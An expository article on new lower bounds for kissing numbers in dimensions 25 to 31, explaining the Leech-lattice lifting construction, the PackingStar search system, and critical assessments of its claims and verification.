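| 28 | 24 | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| 29 | 40 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| 30 | 72 | 24 | 0 | 48 |
| 31 | 126 | 24 | 27 | 75 |

No part can have more than three vectors, so the multiplier can't exceed two thirds of the size of the small configuration. The splits in dimensions 26, 28 and 30 reach this limit. In dimensions 27, 29 and 31, the splits give multipliers of 7, 24 and 75, while the limit would allow 8, 26 and 84. Cohn and colleagues wrote that they did not know the best way to apply their theorem.

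### Subsets of 288, 480 and 488 vectors

The other ingredient is a large compatible subset. Cohn and colleagues constructed one with 288 vectors by hand from the Nordstrom–Robinson code, a list of 256 strings of 16 bits in which any two differ in at least six places. Each string gives a vector with sixteen coordinates ±1/4. Any two of these vectors agree in at most ten places and disagree in at least six, so their cosine is at most (10 − 6)/16 = 1/4. The other 32 vectors have a single nonzero coordinate, ±1. Their cosine is ±1/4 with each of the first 256 and at most 0 with one another. The 288 vectors fit inside the Leech lattice configuration because the lattice they generate, the 16-dimensional Barnes–Wall lattice, has a copy inside the Leech lattice.

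This subset was enough to beat all seven records from 1982. In dimension 25 it gives 196,848 spheres, 192 more than the 1982 record. A computer search then found a subset of 480 vectors, which was used for the published 2011 records. Delsarte's method gives an upper bound of 850 vectors for any compatible subset.

The 2011 search was greedy: it went through the Leech lattice vectors in some order and kept each one that touched none of those already kept. Each vector touches 4,600 others, so keeping it rules those out. For the vector with 4 in its first two coordinates, these are 88 vectors with two entries ±4, 2,464 with eight entries ±2 and 2,048 with an entry ±3. An early choice can therefore block many better ones, and the search never undoes it. In random order, it keeps only about 238 vectors on average, according to *Improved Lower Bounds for Kissing Numbers in Dimensions 25 Through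 31* (Kallal, Kan and Wang, 2016).

Their own work began in 2015 as a research project at PROMYS, a summer mathematics programme for secondary-school students, where Cohn suggested the problem and mentored them. They used simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a change that makes the result worse. About half the time, their program added a random vector compatible with the current subset, if there was one. Otherwise it picked a random member and removed it with a probability that depended on a number called the temperature. At a high temperature it removed most of the members it picked, which let the search escape from subsets that could not be extended. The temperature then fell steadily to zero, making the search purely greedy. To save computing time, the program added and removed vectors in opposite pairs. Starting from greedy subsets, it reached a subset of 488 vectors.

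Multiplying 488 by the multipliers reproduces the 2016 records up to dimension 30:

| Dimension | Multiplier × 488 | Plus 196,560 | 2016 record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 488 | 197,048 | 197,048 |
| 26 | 1,952 | 198,512 | 198,512 |
| 27 | 3,416 | 199,976 | 199,976 |
| 28 | 7,808 | 204,368 | 204,368 |
| 29 | 11,712 | 208,272 | 208,272 |
| 30 | 23,424 | 219,984 | 219,984 |
| 31 | 36,600 | 233,160 | 232,874 |

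### Why dimension 31 falls short

Dimension 31 needs 51 compatible subsets with no vector in common, one for each triangle or pair. Applying the symmetries of the Leech lattice to one good subset gives other compatible subsets of the same size, because symmetries preserve all angles. But these copies may overlap.

In 2011, Cohn and colleagues used an averaging argument to prove that a 480-vector subset has a disjoint copy. A random symmetry is equally likely to send a given vector to any of the 196,560, so a random copy of the subset shares on average 480 × 480/196,560, or about 1.17, vectors with the original. At least one copy must share no more than this average. The subset is antipodal, so shared vectors come in opposite pairs and their number is even. That copy therefore shares no vectors with the original.

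For the third subset, the average overlap doubles to 2.34, so one may have to delete two vectors, leaving 478. The guaranteed size keeps falling as the earlier subsets use up more of the Leech lattice vectors, reaching 426 by the 51st subset.

Kallal and colleagues instead tried random symmetries by computer until they found a copy disjoint from all the earlier ones. When they could not find one, they deleted the overlap and kept the largest remainder they had seen. This gave them 24 disjoint subsets with the full 488 vectors, which surprised them because a random 24th copy would share about 28 vectors with the first 23. They took their success as a sign of some deeper structure in the lattice.

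Dimension 30 needs exactly 24 subsets, so its record has the full multiple of 488. In dimension 31, the 27 further subsets all have fewer than 488 vectors. They have 12,890 in total, about 477 each, whereas full-sized subsets would have 13,176. Each of these subsets goes with an opposite pair and counts once, so the record is 286 below the 233,160 that full-sized subsets would give.

In the higher dimensions, the better copies contributed more than the larger subset did. In dimension 31, using 488 vectors with the 2011 averaging argument would have raised the bound by 540, from 230,872 to 231,412. Explicit copies added another 1,462. In dimension 30, the larger subset added 360 and the explicit copies added 616. In dimensions 25 and 26, the whole gain came from the larger subset.

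Kallal and colleagues said their subsets were almost certainly suboptimal. They could see no pattern in the 488 vectors and suspected that the best subset would have symmetries theirs lacked. PackingStar later found subsets of 496 vectors.

### Room left in the lifted configurations

The 2011 configurations had the same weakness that had drawn attention to the 1982 ones. An unlifted vector has cosine at most 0.408 with any lifted one, so it touches only other unlifted vectors and can still tilt into the new dimensions. Cohn and colleagues pointed this out and did not expect their bounds to be anywhere close to optimal. The best upper bounds they knew exceeded their lower bounds by a factor that grew roughly like 1.4^k in dimension 24 + k, or about ten in dimension 31. In dimension 32, where the 240 vectors of the 8-dimensional configuration split into 80 triangles, lifting gave 266,544 spheres,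 fewer than the record of 276,032.

Neither the 2011 nor the 2016 paper includes auxiliary vectors, and the theorem in each counts only untouched and lifted vectors. Takhanov and Yun credit both papers with a version of the lifting lemma that includes auxiliary vectors, but Ma and colleagues more accurately treat these vectors as an addition to the older construction.

An auxiliary vector has the form (0, w), with 24 zeros followed by a unit vector w in the new coordinates. It is perpendicular to every untouched vector. Its cosine with a lifted vector is √(1/3)·(w·t), which is at most 1/2 exactly when w·t is at most √3/2. This means w must be at least 30 degrees from every t in use. The auxiliary vectors must also be at least 60 degrees from one another.

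In dimension 25 this leaves no room at the standard height, since both directions in the new coordinate, up and down, are already in use. In dimension 26 the vectors t form a hexagon, and all six vectors of a second hexagon, turned by 30 degrees, also fit because each is exactly 30 degrees from its nearest neighbours. With the subsets that Kallal and colleagues already had, these six vectors would have raised the 2016 record in dimension 26 from 198,512 to 198,518.

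## How PackingStar searches, and what was published between November 2025 and February 2026

The 2016 configurations left open at least two possible ways to fit more spheres. Nobody had shown that 488 was the largest possible size for a compatible subset, and nobody had filled the space for auxiliary vectors. PackingStar's configurations use both. Ma and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 17 November 2025.

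### Three versions and an announcement

The short first version reported new lower bounds in dimensions 25 to 31, the rational configuration in dimension 13, and records for tighter angles in dimensions 12, 14 and 17. Its bound in dimension 31 was 238,078 spheres. Ma and colleagues only outlined the search and said they would give the implementation details in a later version. They named one limitation, that PackingStar cannot prove its configurations optimal.

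The team revised the paper in February 2026. The Shanghai Academy of AI for Science announced the results that month, on 14 February according to AcademicJobs' *Kissing Number Breakthrough*. Wang's article in Science and Technology Daily lists dimensions 12, 13, 14, 17, 20, 21 and 25 to 31, so 20 and 21 were added after November. Wang also repeats the team's claim that the work is the first systematic breakthrough by AI in high-dimensional combinatorial geometry and coding theory, which appeared in almost the same words in the first version of the paper.

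A later revision, many times longer, gives 238,350 spheres in dimension 31, 272 more than in November. It also adds records for tighter angles in dimensions 18 and 22 and a configuration in dimension 78. The revision partly removes the limitation about proofs. For the tighter-angle records in dimensions 12, 20, 21 and 22, Ma and colleagues computed upper bounds that match the sizes they had found, though only for configurations that use the same few cosines. They now count 15 improved bounds, including one in dimension 13, where their 1,146 spheres are more than in older rational configurations but fewer than the overall record of 1,154.

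The long revision also shifts the main focus to what Ma and colleagues call extremal configuration spaces. Such a space contains all the different configurations of one size that use a given list of cosines and can't be extended by another vector with cosines from that list. An extremal configuration is therefore not necessarily the largest possible. They report more than 8,000 extremal configurations. Over 6,000 of these are in dimension 14, and those all have the same size.

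### Finding the cosines that recur

PackingStar builds Gram matrices from a short list of permitted cosines, which comes from a preliminary simulation in ordinary coordinates. In n dimensions, the simulation takes n − 1 independent vectors from those already placed and searches for a new unit vector whose cosine with each of them is exactly 1/2, which means the new sphere touches the n − 1 corresponding spheres. These n − 1 equations fix the new vector except for its component perpendicular to all the chosen vectors. Because the new vector must have length 1, there are at most two solutions, one on each side of the hyperplane spanned by the chosen vectors.

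For example, a unit vector in three dimensions that has cosine 1/2 with both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) must have 1/2 as its first two coordinates, so its third is √(1/2) or −√(1/2). The two solutions have cosine 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/2 = 0 with each other. The coordinates include an irrational number, but the only cosines among the four vectors are 0 and 1/2.

Since the simulation tries every choice of n − 1 vectors, it usually has many candidates for the next sphere. It chooses among them by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that uses the results of earlier runs to guide later ones. Each candidate gets the score

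Q + c·√(ln N / M),

where Q is the estimated value of the candidate, based on how many spheres the runs through it ended with, N is the number of visits to the current arrangement, M is the number of times the search has tried this candidate, and c is a constant. The second term is large for candidates with few trials, which stops the search from settling too early on one that happened to do well. A run ends when no further sphere fits. Ma and colleagues recorded how often each cosine occurred until the frequencies settled on a discrete set.

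This procedure favours arrangements in which many outer balls touch each other. In three dimensions it could never produce the icosahedral arrangement, where no outer balls touch, but twelve balls also fit in arrangements with many contacts. In a dimension where the kissing number is unknown, however, the list of cosines could lack one that a better configuration needs.

### Adding a vector

The main search alternates between two programs. The first, the Filler, adds one vector at a time. If the matrix has m rows, it generates m cosines between a new vector and the existing ones, which become a new column and, by symmetry, a new row.

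For the first n vectors, the Filler may propose any cosines from the list as long as the enlarged matrix stays positive semidefinite and its rank rises by one, which ensures that each new vector is independent of the earlier ones. These n vectors, called the core, determine almost everything that follows.

To see why, let A be the Gram matrix of the core vectors x1, …, xn. They span the whole space, so any new vector x is a combination a1x1 + … + anxn. Taking the inner product of x with each core vector gives n equations. In matrix form these are g = Aa, where g is the column of cosines between x and the core, and a is the column of coefficients. The core vectors are independent, so A has an inverse and a = A⁻¹g. The n cosines in g therefore fix x completely. If y is any other vector and h is its column of cosines with the core, then

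x·y = hᵀA⁻¹g,

where hᵀ is h written as a row. Setting y = x gives the condition that x has length 1, which is gᵀA⁻¹g = 1.

The hexagon shows how strong this condition is. Let the core be v1 and v2, whose cosine is 1/2, and let p and q be the cosines of a new vector with v1 and v2. The length condition then simplifies to p² − pq + q² = 3/4. With the permitted cosines 1/2, −1/2 and −1, there are nine pairs (p, q) to try, and only four satisfy the equation:

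- (−1/2, 1/2), which gives v3
- (−1, −1/2), which gives v4
- (−1/2, −1), which gives v5
- (1/2, −1/2), which gives v6

The formula for x·y gives the remaining entries of the matrix. The entry for v3 and v4 is 1/2, which is correct because they are neighbours.

In general, the Filler chooses n cosines, computes all the others, and rejects the vector if its length is wrong or a computed cosine is not allowed. The allowed values for the computed cosines can be the same list as for the chosen ones, a different list, or any value of at most 1/2.

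The number of ways to choose n cosines can still be very large. The rational configuration in dimension 13 uses six different cosines, which gives 6¹³, or about 13 billion, ways to choose 13 entries. The Filler therefore samples permissible rows at random and keeps a tree of those it has tried. As in the simulation, a branch scores well if it has led to large matrices or has had few visits. An untried row counts as a branch with value zero and no visits, so the Filler opens a new branch only when the novelty bonus exceeds the scores of existing branches. From the end of a branch, it adds random permissible rows until none fits. One unlucky row can end a run early, so the Filler makes several runs and keeps the largest result.

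The long revision also describes a way to abandon many branches at once. When a matrix first contains a core, PackingStar uses p-adic invariants to compute a label from it. Every core of the same rational configuration gives the same label. One part of the label is the determinant of the core's Gram matrix, up to multiplication by the square of a rational number. In the plane, the Gram matrix of two unit vectors has determinant 1 − 1/4 = 3/4 if they are 60 degrees apart and 1 if they are perpendicular. Since 3/4 is not the square of a rational number, no rational configuration in the plane can contain both a 60-degree pair and a 90-degree pair.

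Ma and colleagues found that branches with the same label tend to end at similar sizes, so PackingStar keeps statistics for each label. Once a label has come up often enough and its final sizes are small and vary little, the search stops exploring branches with that label. The computation requires rational cosines, so it would not apply to the larger dimension 13 configuration of 1999.

### Deleting vectors

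A search that only adds vectors can get stuck when its earlier choices leave no room for more, as the greedy search of 2011 did. PackingStar's second program, the Corrector, deletes vectors from a full matrix so that the Filler can try again.

The Corrector is a neural network with 35.5 million parameters. Its input is only each vector's list of cosines with the core, since these n columns determine the entire matrix by the formula above. Twelve attention layers compare the vectors with one another. Ma and colleagues designed the network so that renumbering the spheres changes only the order of the outputs. It outputs a probability of keeping each vector, and a random draw then decides whether the vector stays, except that the core vectors always stay.

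The Filler completes the reduced matrix, and the two programs alternate for a fixed number of rounds. In each round, the Corrector's reward is proportional to the change in the number of vectors. If it deletes 20 vectors and the Filler then adds 23, the change is +3. Over an episode, the changes add up to the final size minus the starting size. This agrees with the simpler account in the main text, where the two programs share one reward, the number of rows in the final matrix. The first version wrote the same reward as the sum of the squares of the diagonal entries, which equals the number of rows because every diagonal entry is 1.

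The Filler learns by updating the statistics in its tree. The Corrector is a neural network trained with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning method that limits how far one update can shift the network's choices. An additional training term pushes the network to represent vectors similarly when they have the same number of neighbours at every cosine.

Ma and colleagues call this a cooperative game, but it has no opponent and only one score. The search is similar in form to the 2016 search by Kallal, Kan and Wang, except that the Corrector learns which vectors to delete instead of picking them at random.

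It is harder to tell whether the learning makes much difference. The long revision includes an ablation, a test with the Corrector switched off, on nine tasks, but it shows the results in a graph and gives no numbers in the text. Switching off the Corrector also removes both the ability to delete vectors during a run and the learned choice of which to delete. Random deletions had already been enough to reach 488 vectors in 2016. A comparison with random deletions, given the same computing time, would isolate the network's contribution.

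### Starting again from the pieces

When a game ends, PackingStar counts how often each cosine occurs in each row of the finished matrix and groups the rows with the same counts. It then repeats the procedure inside each group until all the rows in a group have equal counts.

A small example is the arrangement of twelve balls around a thirteenth in which six balls form a ring around the middle, three lie on top and three directly below those. Each ball in the ring has another ball opposite it, so its row in the Gram matrix contains the cosine −1. The top and bottom balls have no opposites, and their rows contain −1/3 and −5/6 instead. Counting the cosines in each row therefore separates the ring from the other six balls. The ring's Gram matrix has rank 2, and the ring is a hexagon, the best configuration in the plane.

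Each group can serve as the starting matrix for a new game, usually in the dimension equal to its rank. The new game may also use different permitted cosines, so a group found in one problem can start the search in another.

This step produced the larger compatible subsets for dimensions 25 to 31. PackingStar first collected different subsets of 488 vectors, the size of the 2016 record. One highly symmetric subset contained part of the best 16-dimensional configuration with cosine limit 1/4, which was already known in this setting as the 288-vector subset of 2011. Restarting the search from this part led to subsets of 496 vectors.

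### The claim of no human priors

In the conclusion of the first version of their paper, Ma and colleagues wrote that PackingStar was "trained from scratch without any human-designed priors". A prior here is knowledge built into a system before it starts learning.

This claim is defensible as a description of the training. The reward only counts vectors, so it does not favour any known construction. The permitted cosines can come from the simulation, and a game can start from an almost empty matrix. But according to the first version, a game could also start from geometric priors, so the claim was already too broad for the system as a whole.

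It does not fit the records in dimensions 25 to 31, where the Filler could choose only from the 196,560 Leech lattice vectors, and the resulting subsets went into the lifting construction of 2011. The search would have been far harder without the lattice, the template and the target of 488.

These restrictions also made most of the Gram matrix method unnecessary. Any set of Leech lattice vectors has a positive semidefinite Gram matrix of rank at most 24, so there is no need to test whether a proposed table of cosines corresponds to real vectors. The remaining task is to find a large compatible subset, the same problem that Kallal, Kan and Wang had worked on.

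The list of cosines contained only −1, 0 and ±1/4, though a compatible subset may also contain −1/2. Leaving out −1/2 amounts to searching only for antipodal subsets. If v belongs to a subset with cosines from this list, the cosines of −v with the other members are also on the list, so −v can always be added. The 2016 search had the same restriction.

The first version also credits one of its authors with practical insights into lattices and error-correcting codes, particularly for dimension 31, and thanks Cohn for helping to identify the new structures. Wang's article describes humans as setting the boundaries of the research and the AI as searching within them, which is the more accurate description for dimensions 25 to 31.

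### The comparison with AlphaEvolve

The first version also claimed that PackingStar scales to higher dimensions "while AlphaEvolve cannot". Ma and colleagues argued that a search over coordinates becomes unmanageable as the dimension grows and suffers from numerical instability. Coordinates vary continuously, and they change when a configuration is rotated. Rotation leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, and with a short list of cosines there are only finitely many ways to fill it in. They thought AlphaEvolve had probably reached 593 by adjusting the coordinates of the known 592-sphere configuration in dimension 11. That configuration is not jammed, so they doubted the same approach would work elsewhere.

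Using a finite list of exact cosines avoids rounding errors, but the argument does not show that AlphaEvolve cannot scale. AlphaEvolve searches over programs, and a program could work with Gram matrices or choose vectors from the Leech lattice. Loose spheres are also not unique to dimension 11, since the earlier records in dimensions 25 to 31 had them too.

Cosines also differ less from coordinates than they seem to. A vector's cosines with n core vectors are n coordinates along axes that need not be perpendicular, and the Corrector takes these cosines as input. A Gram matrix does not save space either, because it has an entry for every pair of vectors. PackingStar's configuration in dimension 25 has about 4.9 million coordinates but 19.4 billion pairs. The search was feasible because it dealt with subsets of 496 vectors, which have 122,760 pairs each, and left the rest to the lifting construction.

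The search can find only configurations whose cosines are on its finite list. In dimension 13, for example, a list of rational cosines rules out the 1999 record configuration. Ma and colleagues criticised the 593-sphere configuration for having no clear geometric structure, but a search built on recurring cosines is poorly suited to finding such configurations. Numerical coordinates have also worked above dimension 24, as in Takhanov and Yun's later work.

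The results do not settle the matter, because the two systems improved the lower bound on the ordinary kissing number in different dimensions, AlphaEvolve in 11 and PackingStar in 25 to 31. In the long revision, Ma and colleagues take a milder position and call PackingStar "complementary" to systems such as AlphaEvolve.

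## The new records in dimensions 25 to 31

PackingStar raised the lower bound in every dimension from 25 to 31. The old values below come from Kallal, Kan and Wang (2016), and the new ones from the long revision by Ma and colleagues.

| Dimension | Old bound | New bound | Gain | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 197,048 | 197,056 | 8 | 0.004% |
| 26 | 198,512 | 198,550 | 38 | 0.019% |
| 27 | 199,976 | 200,044 | 68 | 0.034% |
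| 28 | 204,368 | 204,520 | 152 | 0.074% |
| 29 | 208,272 | 209,496 | 1,224 | 0.588% |
| 30 | 219,984 | 220,440 | 456 | 0.207% |
| 31 | 232,874 | 238,350 | 5,476 | 2.351% |

The gains total 7,422 spheres, nearly three quarters of them in dimension 31. That is also the only dimension where the bound rose by more than one percent.

The bound in dimension 31 was lower in the first version of the paper because the 42 compatible subsets were together 136 vectors short of full size, and each missing vector reduced the bound by two. Ma and colleagues attributed the shortfall to a lack of computing time and predicted the bound of 238,350 that they later reached.

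### Where the gains came from

All seven configurations use the 2011 lifting construction, in which the number of spheres is 196,560 plus the multiplier times the subset size, plus any auxiliary vectors. PackingStar's subsets have 496 vectors instead of 488, which raises the total in every dimension. The multiplier increased only in dimensions 29 and 31. The configurations from dimension 26 on also include auxiliary vectors, which the 2016 configurations lacked.

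| Dimension | Multiplier, old and new | Gain from larger subsets | Gain from higher multiplier | Auxiliary vectors | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1, 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 26 | 4, 4 | 32 | 0 | 6 | 38 |
| 27 | 7, 7 | 56 | 0 | 12 | 68 |
| 28 | 16, 16 | 128 | 0 | 24 | 152 |
| 29 | 24, 26 | 192 | 992 | 40 | 1,224 |
| 30 | 48, 48 | 384 | 0 | 72 | 456 |
| 31 | 75, 84 | 886 | 4,464 | 126 | 5,476 |

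Dimension 29 shows how the split works. The 2016 record was 196,560 + 24 × 488 = 208,272.

1. Replacing 488 by 496 adds 24 × 8 = 192, for a total of 208,464.
2. Raising the multiplier from 24 to 26 adds 2 × 496 = 992, for a total of 209,456.
3. The auxiliary vectors add 40, for a total of 209,496.

The split depends slightly on the order of the steps. If the multiplier is increased first, it accounts for 2 × 488 = 976 spheres and the larger subsets for 26 × 8 = 208. Either way, most of the gain did not need the new subsets. With the 488-vector subsets of 2016, the new multiplier and the auxiliary vectors would have given 209,288 spheres, a gain of 1,016 out of the total 1,224.

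Over all seven dimensions, the higher multipliers account for 5,456 spheres, the larger subsets for 1,686 and the auxiliary vectors for 280.

### The seven dimensions in turn

**Dimension 25.** The multiplier is 1 and there are no auxiliary vectors, so the record depends only on the size of one compatible subset. The construction keeps 196,064 of the Leech lattice vectors in place and replaces each of the other 496 with two copies.

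**Dimension 26.** Eight more vectors per subset add 4 × 8 = 32 spheres. The other six new spheres form the second hexagon that the 2016 configuration had left room for.

**Dimension 27.** PackingStar kept the 2011 split of the 12 vectors in the new coordinates. The larger subsets add 56 spheres, and the auxiliary vectors add 12. An auxiliary vector w must satisfy w·t ≤ √3/2, about 0.866, for every vector t used in the lifting. If the vectors t have two coordinates ±1 and one coordinate 0, scaled to length 1, a second copy of the same twelve, turned by 45 degrees about a coordinate axis, meets this condition, because the largest value of w·t is (2 + √2)/4, about 0.854. Dividing this value by √3 gives the cosine between the auxiliary and the lifted vector, about 0.493, which is among the cosines Ma and colleagues list for their configuration.

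**Dimension 28.** The larger subsets add 16 × 8 = 128 vectors. The 24 auxiliary vectors can be the eight with a single nonzero coordinate ±1 and the sixteen with all four coordinates ±1/2. Their inner products with the original 24 vectors are at most √2/2, about 0.707, well below the limit. No other choice could add more than 24, because the auxiliary vectors themselves form a kissing configuration and K(4) = 24.

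In **dimension 29**, the 40 auxiliary vectors can again come from a rotated copy of the original configuration. The rotation is by 45 degrees in the plane of the first two new coordinates and in the plane of the third and fourth, and it leaves the fifth fixed. The largest value of w·t is 0.854, as in dimension 27.

**Dimension 30.** The 2011 split already had the highest possible multiplier, 48, so the gain is 48 × 8 = 384 vectors from the subsets and 72 auxiliary vectors. Takhanov and Yun give the largest inner product between the two sets of 72 as exactly √3/2. Some auxiliary spheres therefore touch lifted ones, as in dimension 26. The configuration consists of 184,656 untouched, 35,712 lifted and 72 auxiliary vectors.

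**Dimension 31.** Larger subsets add 886 spheres. Eight extra vectors per subset account for 75 × 8 = 600 of these, and the other 286 make up for 27 subsets in the 2016 record, by Kallal and colleagues, that had fewer than 488 vectors. Raising the multiplier from 75 to 84 adds 9 × 496 = 4,464, and the auxiliary vectors add 126.

The new split in dimension 31 also needs only 42 disjoint subsets, compared with 51 for the old one. Finding 42 at full size is still not automatic, because a random copy of a 496-vector subset shares about 51 vectors in total with 41 disjoint subsets of that size. If the 42 subsets had only the sizes that the 2011 averaging argument guarantees, they would have about 1,000 fewer vectors in total, and the configuration would have about 2,000 fewer spheres.

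### The 496-vector subset

PackingStar reached 496 vectors by restarting from a 16-dimensional piece. Their structure can be described in a few lines, unlike that of the 488 vectors from 2016.

The subset consists of 28 blocks of 16 vectors and one block of 48. Within each block, the vectors form opposite pairs that are perpendicular to one another. Each small block has 8 pairs and spans 8 dimensions, while the large block has 24 pairs and spans all 24 dimensions.

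In the coordinates where every Leech lattice vector has squared length 32, two vectors are compatible if their inner product is at most 8. The block of 48 vectors comes from grouping the 24 coordinates into 12 pairs. Each pair contributes the four vectors with ±4 in its two coordinates and zeros elsewhere.

These 48 vectors severely restrict the other 448:

- A vector with ±4 in two places that are not a couple shares one place with some vectors of the block. For one of them the signs match there, and the inner product is 16.
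- A vector with one entry ±3 and the rest ±1 has inner product 12 + 4 = 16 with one of the four vectors on the couple that contains the ±3.
- A vector with eight entries ±2 has inner product 8 + 8 = 16 with a vector of the block if both places of a couple are among its eight.

So all the remaining vectors must have eight entries of ±2, each in a different couple. Such a vector has cosine ±1/4 with 32 of the 48 vectors and is perpendicular to the other 16.

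The small blocks are also as large as possible for compatible vectors with entries ±2 in the same eight places. Two such vectors that differ in d signs have inner product 32 − 8d. Each has an even number of minus signs, so d is even, and compatibility therefore requires d to be at least 4. At most 16 sign patterns of length eight differ from one another in at least four places, and a full set of 16 forms one of these blocks.

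Ma and colleagues sort the 28 small blocks into groups of 8, 8 and 12, which contain 128, 128 and 192 vectors. They divide the 24 coordinates into three sets of eight, and the vectors in each group are zero on one of these sets, so each group lies in the other 16 coordinates. Within its 16 coordinates, the group of 192 extends to 288 compatible vectors. These form a copy of the subset that Cohn and colleagues built by hand in 2011, from which the search began. The final subset keeps two thirds of this copy and improves on the 2011 subset by also using the remaining eight coordinates. The two groups of 128 are of a different type, and each extends to at most 160 vectors within its own 16 coordinates.

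Kallal and colleagues had guessed that the best subset would have symmetries that theirs lacked. The new subset has at least 64 symmetries that only change the signs of coordinates. Only eight of these also map the whole set of Leech lattice vectors to itself. The other 56 preserve the subset but move some of the remaining Leech lattice vectors off the lattice, so a search that used only the lattice's own symmetries would not have included them.

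The team's public data contain six different 496-vector subsets, which Ma and colleagues distinguish by the pattern of pairs with cosine exactly 1/4. They do not claim that the list is complete.

### Twelve triangles in dimension 5

The 2011 split of the 40 vectors in dimension 5 had 16 parts, which gave a multiplier of 24. No part can have more than three vectors, so any split needs at least 14 parts. PackingStar found a split into 14 parts (12 triangles and 2 opposite pairs), which raised the multiplier to 26.

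A split of this type is easy to write down by hand, though it need not be the same as PackingStar's. Let e1, …, e5 be the unit vectors along the five axes. Before scaling, the 40 vectors are all those of the form ±ei ± ej. For each of the three choices (i, j) = (3, 4), (4, 5) and (5, 3), take four triangles:

- e1 − ei, ei − ej, ej − e1
- e1 + ei, ej − ei, −e1 − ej
- e2 − ei, ei + ej, −e2 − ej
- e2 + ei, −ei − ej, ej − e2

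The three vectors in each line have the same length and add up to zero, so they form an equilateral triangle. The twelve triangles use every vector once except the four of the form ±e1 ± e2, which make up two opposite pairs.

Cohn and colleagues missed this in 2011 because they split their vectors into hexagons and cut each hexagon into two opposite triangles. A parity argument shows that 14 parts are impossible with hexagons.

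Suppose the 40 vectors split into six hexagons and two opposite pairs. Each hexagon involves three of the five coordinates and contains one opposite pair for each two of those three. Each coordinate appears in eight opposite pairs, and each hexagon uses either two of those eight or none, so an even number are left over. The two leftover pairs must therefore involve the same two coordinates, which makes them ±(ei + ej) and ±(ei − ej).

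There are ten pairs of the type ±(ei + ej), in which both entries have the same sign. Every hexagon contains an even number of them, because the vectors of a triangle add up to zero, so each coordinate used must appear once with a plus and once with a minus. Together, the hexagons would have to contain nine of these pairs, which is impossible because nine is odd. Using triangles without their opposites makes it possible to reach 26.

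### Forty-two triangles in dimension 7

In dimension 7, the 2011 split had 51 parts. PackingStar split all 126 vectors into 42 triangles, which gives a multiplier of 84, the highest possible for these vectors.

Ma and colleagues prove that hexagons could not have done this either. They label the 63 opposite pairs with the 63 nonzero strings of six bits in such a way that the three pairs in any hexagon have labels x, y and x + y, where the addition is bit by bit and 1 + 1 = 0. For each label they compute

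q(x) = x1x4 + x2x5 + x3x6,

again with 1 + 1 = 0. In every hexagon, an odd number of the three labels have q = 1. If 21 hexagons made up all the vectors, the total number of labels with q = 1 would be a sum of 21 odd numbers and hence odd. But exactly 28 labels have q = 1.

The closest that hexagons can come is a multiplier of 83, using 20 hexagons and three perpendicular opposite pairs, for 43 parts in all. Only the last of the nine steps from 75 to 84 therefore required giving up the symmetry between a triangle and its opposite. In PackingStar's split, no triangle occurs together with its opposite, and each opposite pair meets exactly two triangles, one through each of its vectors. Ma and colleagues leave a conceptual explanation of this arrangement as an open question.

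This part of the work produced most of the new spheres, but it is a small search problem. Each of the 126 vectors makes a cosine of −1/2 with 32 others and belongs to 16 triangles, so there are 126 × 16/3 = 672 triangles to choose from. The task is to pick 42 that use every vector exactly once. In dimension 5 there are only 80 triangles. Exact cover problems like this have standard solvers and don't require reinforcement learning, so anyone could have found the improvement since 2011.

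### How the records were checked

The configuration in dimension 31 has 28.4 billion pairs of vectors, but the lifting construction makes it unnecessary to compute them all. One has to check that

- the 42 subsets consist of Leech lattice vectors and have none in common,
- the inner products within each subset are at most 8, which takes 122,760 comparisons per subset and about 5.2 million in all,
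- the 126 vectors in the new coordinates form a kissing configuration and the 42 triangles use each of them once,
- the auxiliary vectors are far enough from one another and from the 126.

The first two checks use only whole numbers, so rounding cannot affect them. The team published its configurations with code that runs such checks, and the code stores the Leech lattice vectors as whole numbers to avoid rounding errors.

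Ma and colleagues also list the exact cosines in each configuration from dimension 25 to 30. The list for dimension 25 is short enough to derive by hand. The cosine between two untouched vectors is 0, ±1/4, ±1/2 or −1. The cosine between an untouched and a lifted vector is 0, ±1/4 or ±1/2 multiplied by √(2/3), which gives 0, ±√6/12 or ±√6/6. The cosine between two lifted vectors is 2/3 times an old cosine, plus or minus 1/3, which adds ±1/6 and ±1/3. Together, these are exactly the values in the published list, and none exceeds 1/2. Because some of them contain √6, the configuration is not rational, although the 496-vector subset is.

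Cohn's *Table of kissing number bounds* (2024) gives the best known lower and upper bounds in dimensions 1 to 48. Ma and colleagues say that the standard databases now list their results. A listing shows that specialists accept a record, but it is weaker evidence than a fresh computation.

Takhanov and Yun provided a check of the PackingStar configurations in September 2026, when they used them as the starting point for their own. This meant recomputing the largest cosines between the untouched vectors and the rest, with rigorous limits on the rounding error. Their construction turns whole blocks of vectors, which leaves the cosines within each block unchanged, so an overlap within one of PackingStar's blocks would have made the new configurations invalid too. The multipliers, subset size and numbers of auxiliary vectors they state all agree with the figures from Ma and colleagues.

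### Two conjectures

In the first version of their paper, Ma and colleagues conjectured that 496 may be the largest possible size for a compatible subset and that the configuration in dimension 25 may therefore be optimal. They had no proof, but they cited the subset's clear geometric structure, its close relation to known parts of the Leech lattice, and what they called strong convergence "across multiple metrics".

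The subset's structure suggests that it may be the largest possible, since many of the best known configurations are highly structured. But the 288-vector subset from 2011 has an even simpler description and is far from the largest. PackingStar's convergence may reflect how it searches as much as the problem itself. It also could not have found a larger subset with a cosine of −1/2, because its list of permitted cosines left out that value, which a compatible subset may contain. The best upper bound that Cohn and colleagues could give for a compatible subset was 850, far above the largest size found.

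The step from the subset to dimension 25 is weaker still. Even if no compatible subset has more than 496 vectors, this limits only configurations made by lifting one subset at the standard height, not kissing configurations in general. The spheres left in place in this configuration do not touch any of the lifted spheres. That had been a sign of room for improvement in 1982 and 2011, and it was again when Takhanov and Yun fitted in two more spheres. In the long revision, Ma and colleagues say that optimality without restrictions on the cosines remains open.

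Ma and colleagues also conjectured that their new template, the way of splitting the vectors in the new coordinates and adding auxiliary ones, was the best possible within this type of construction. They wrote that convergence and "geometric consistency" strongly suggested this.

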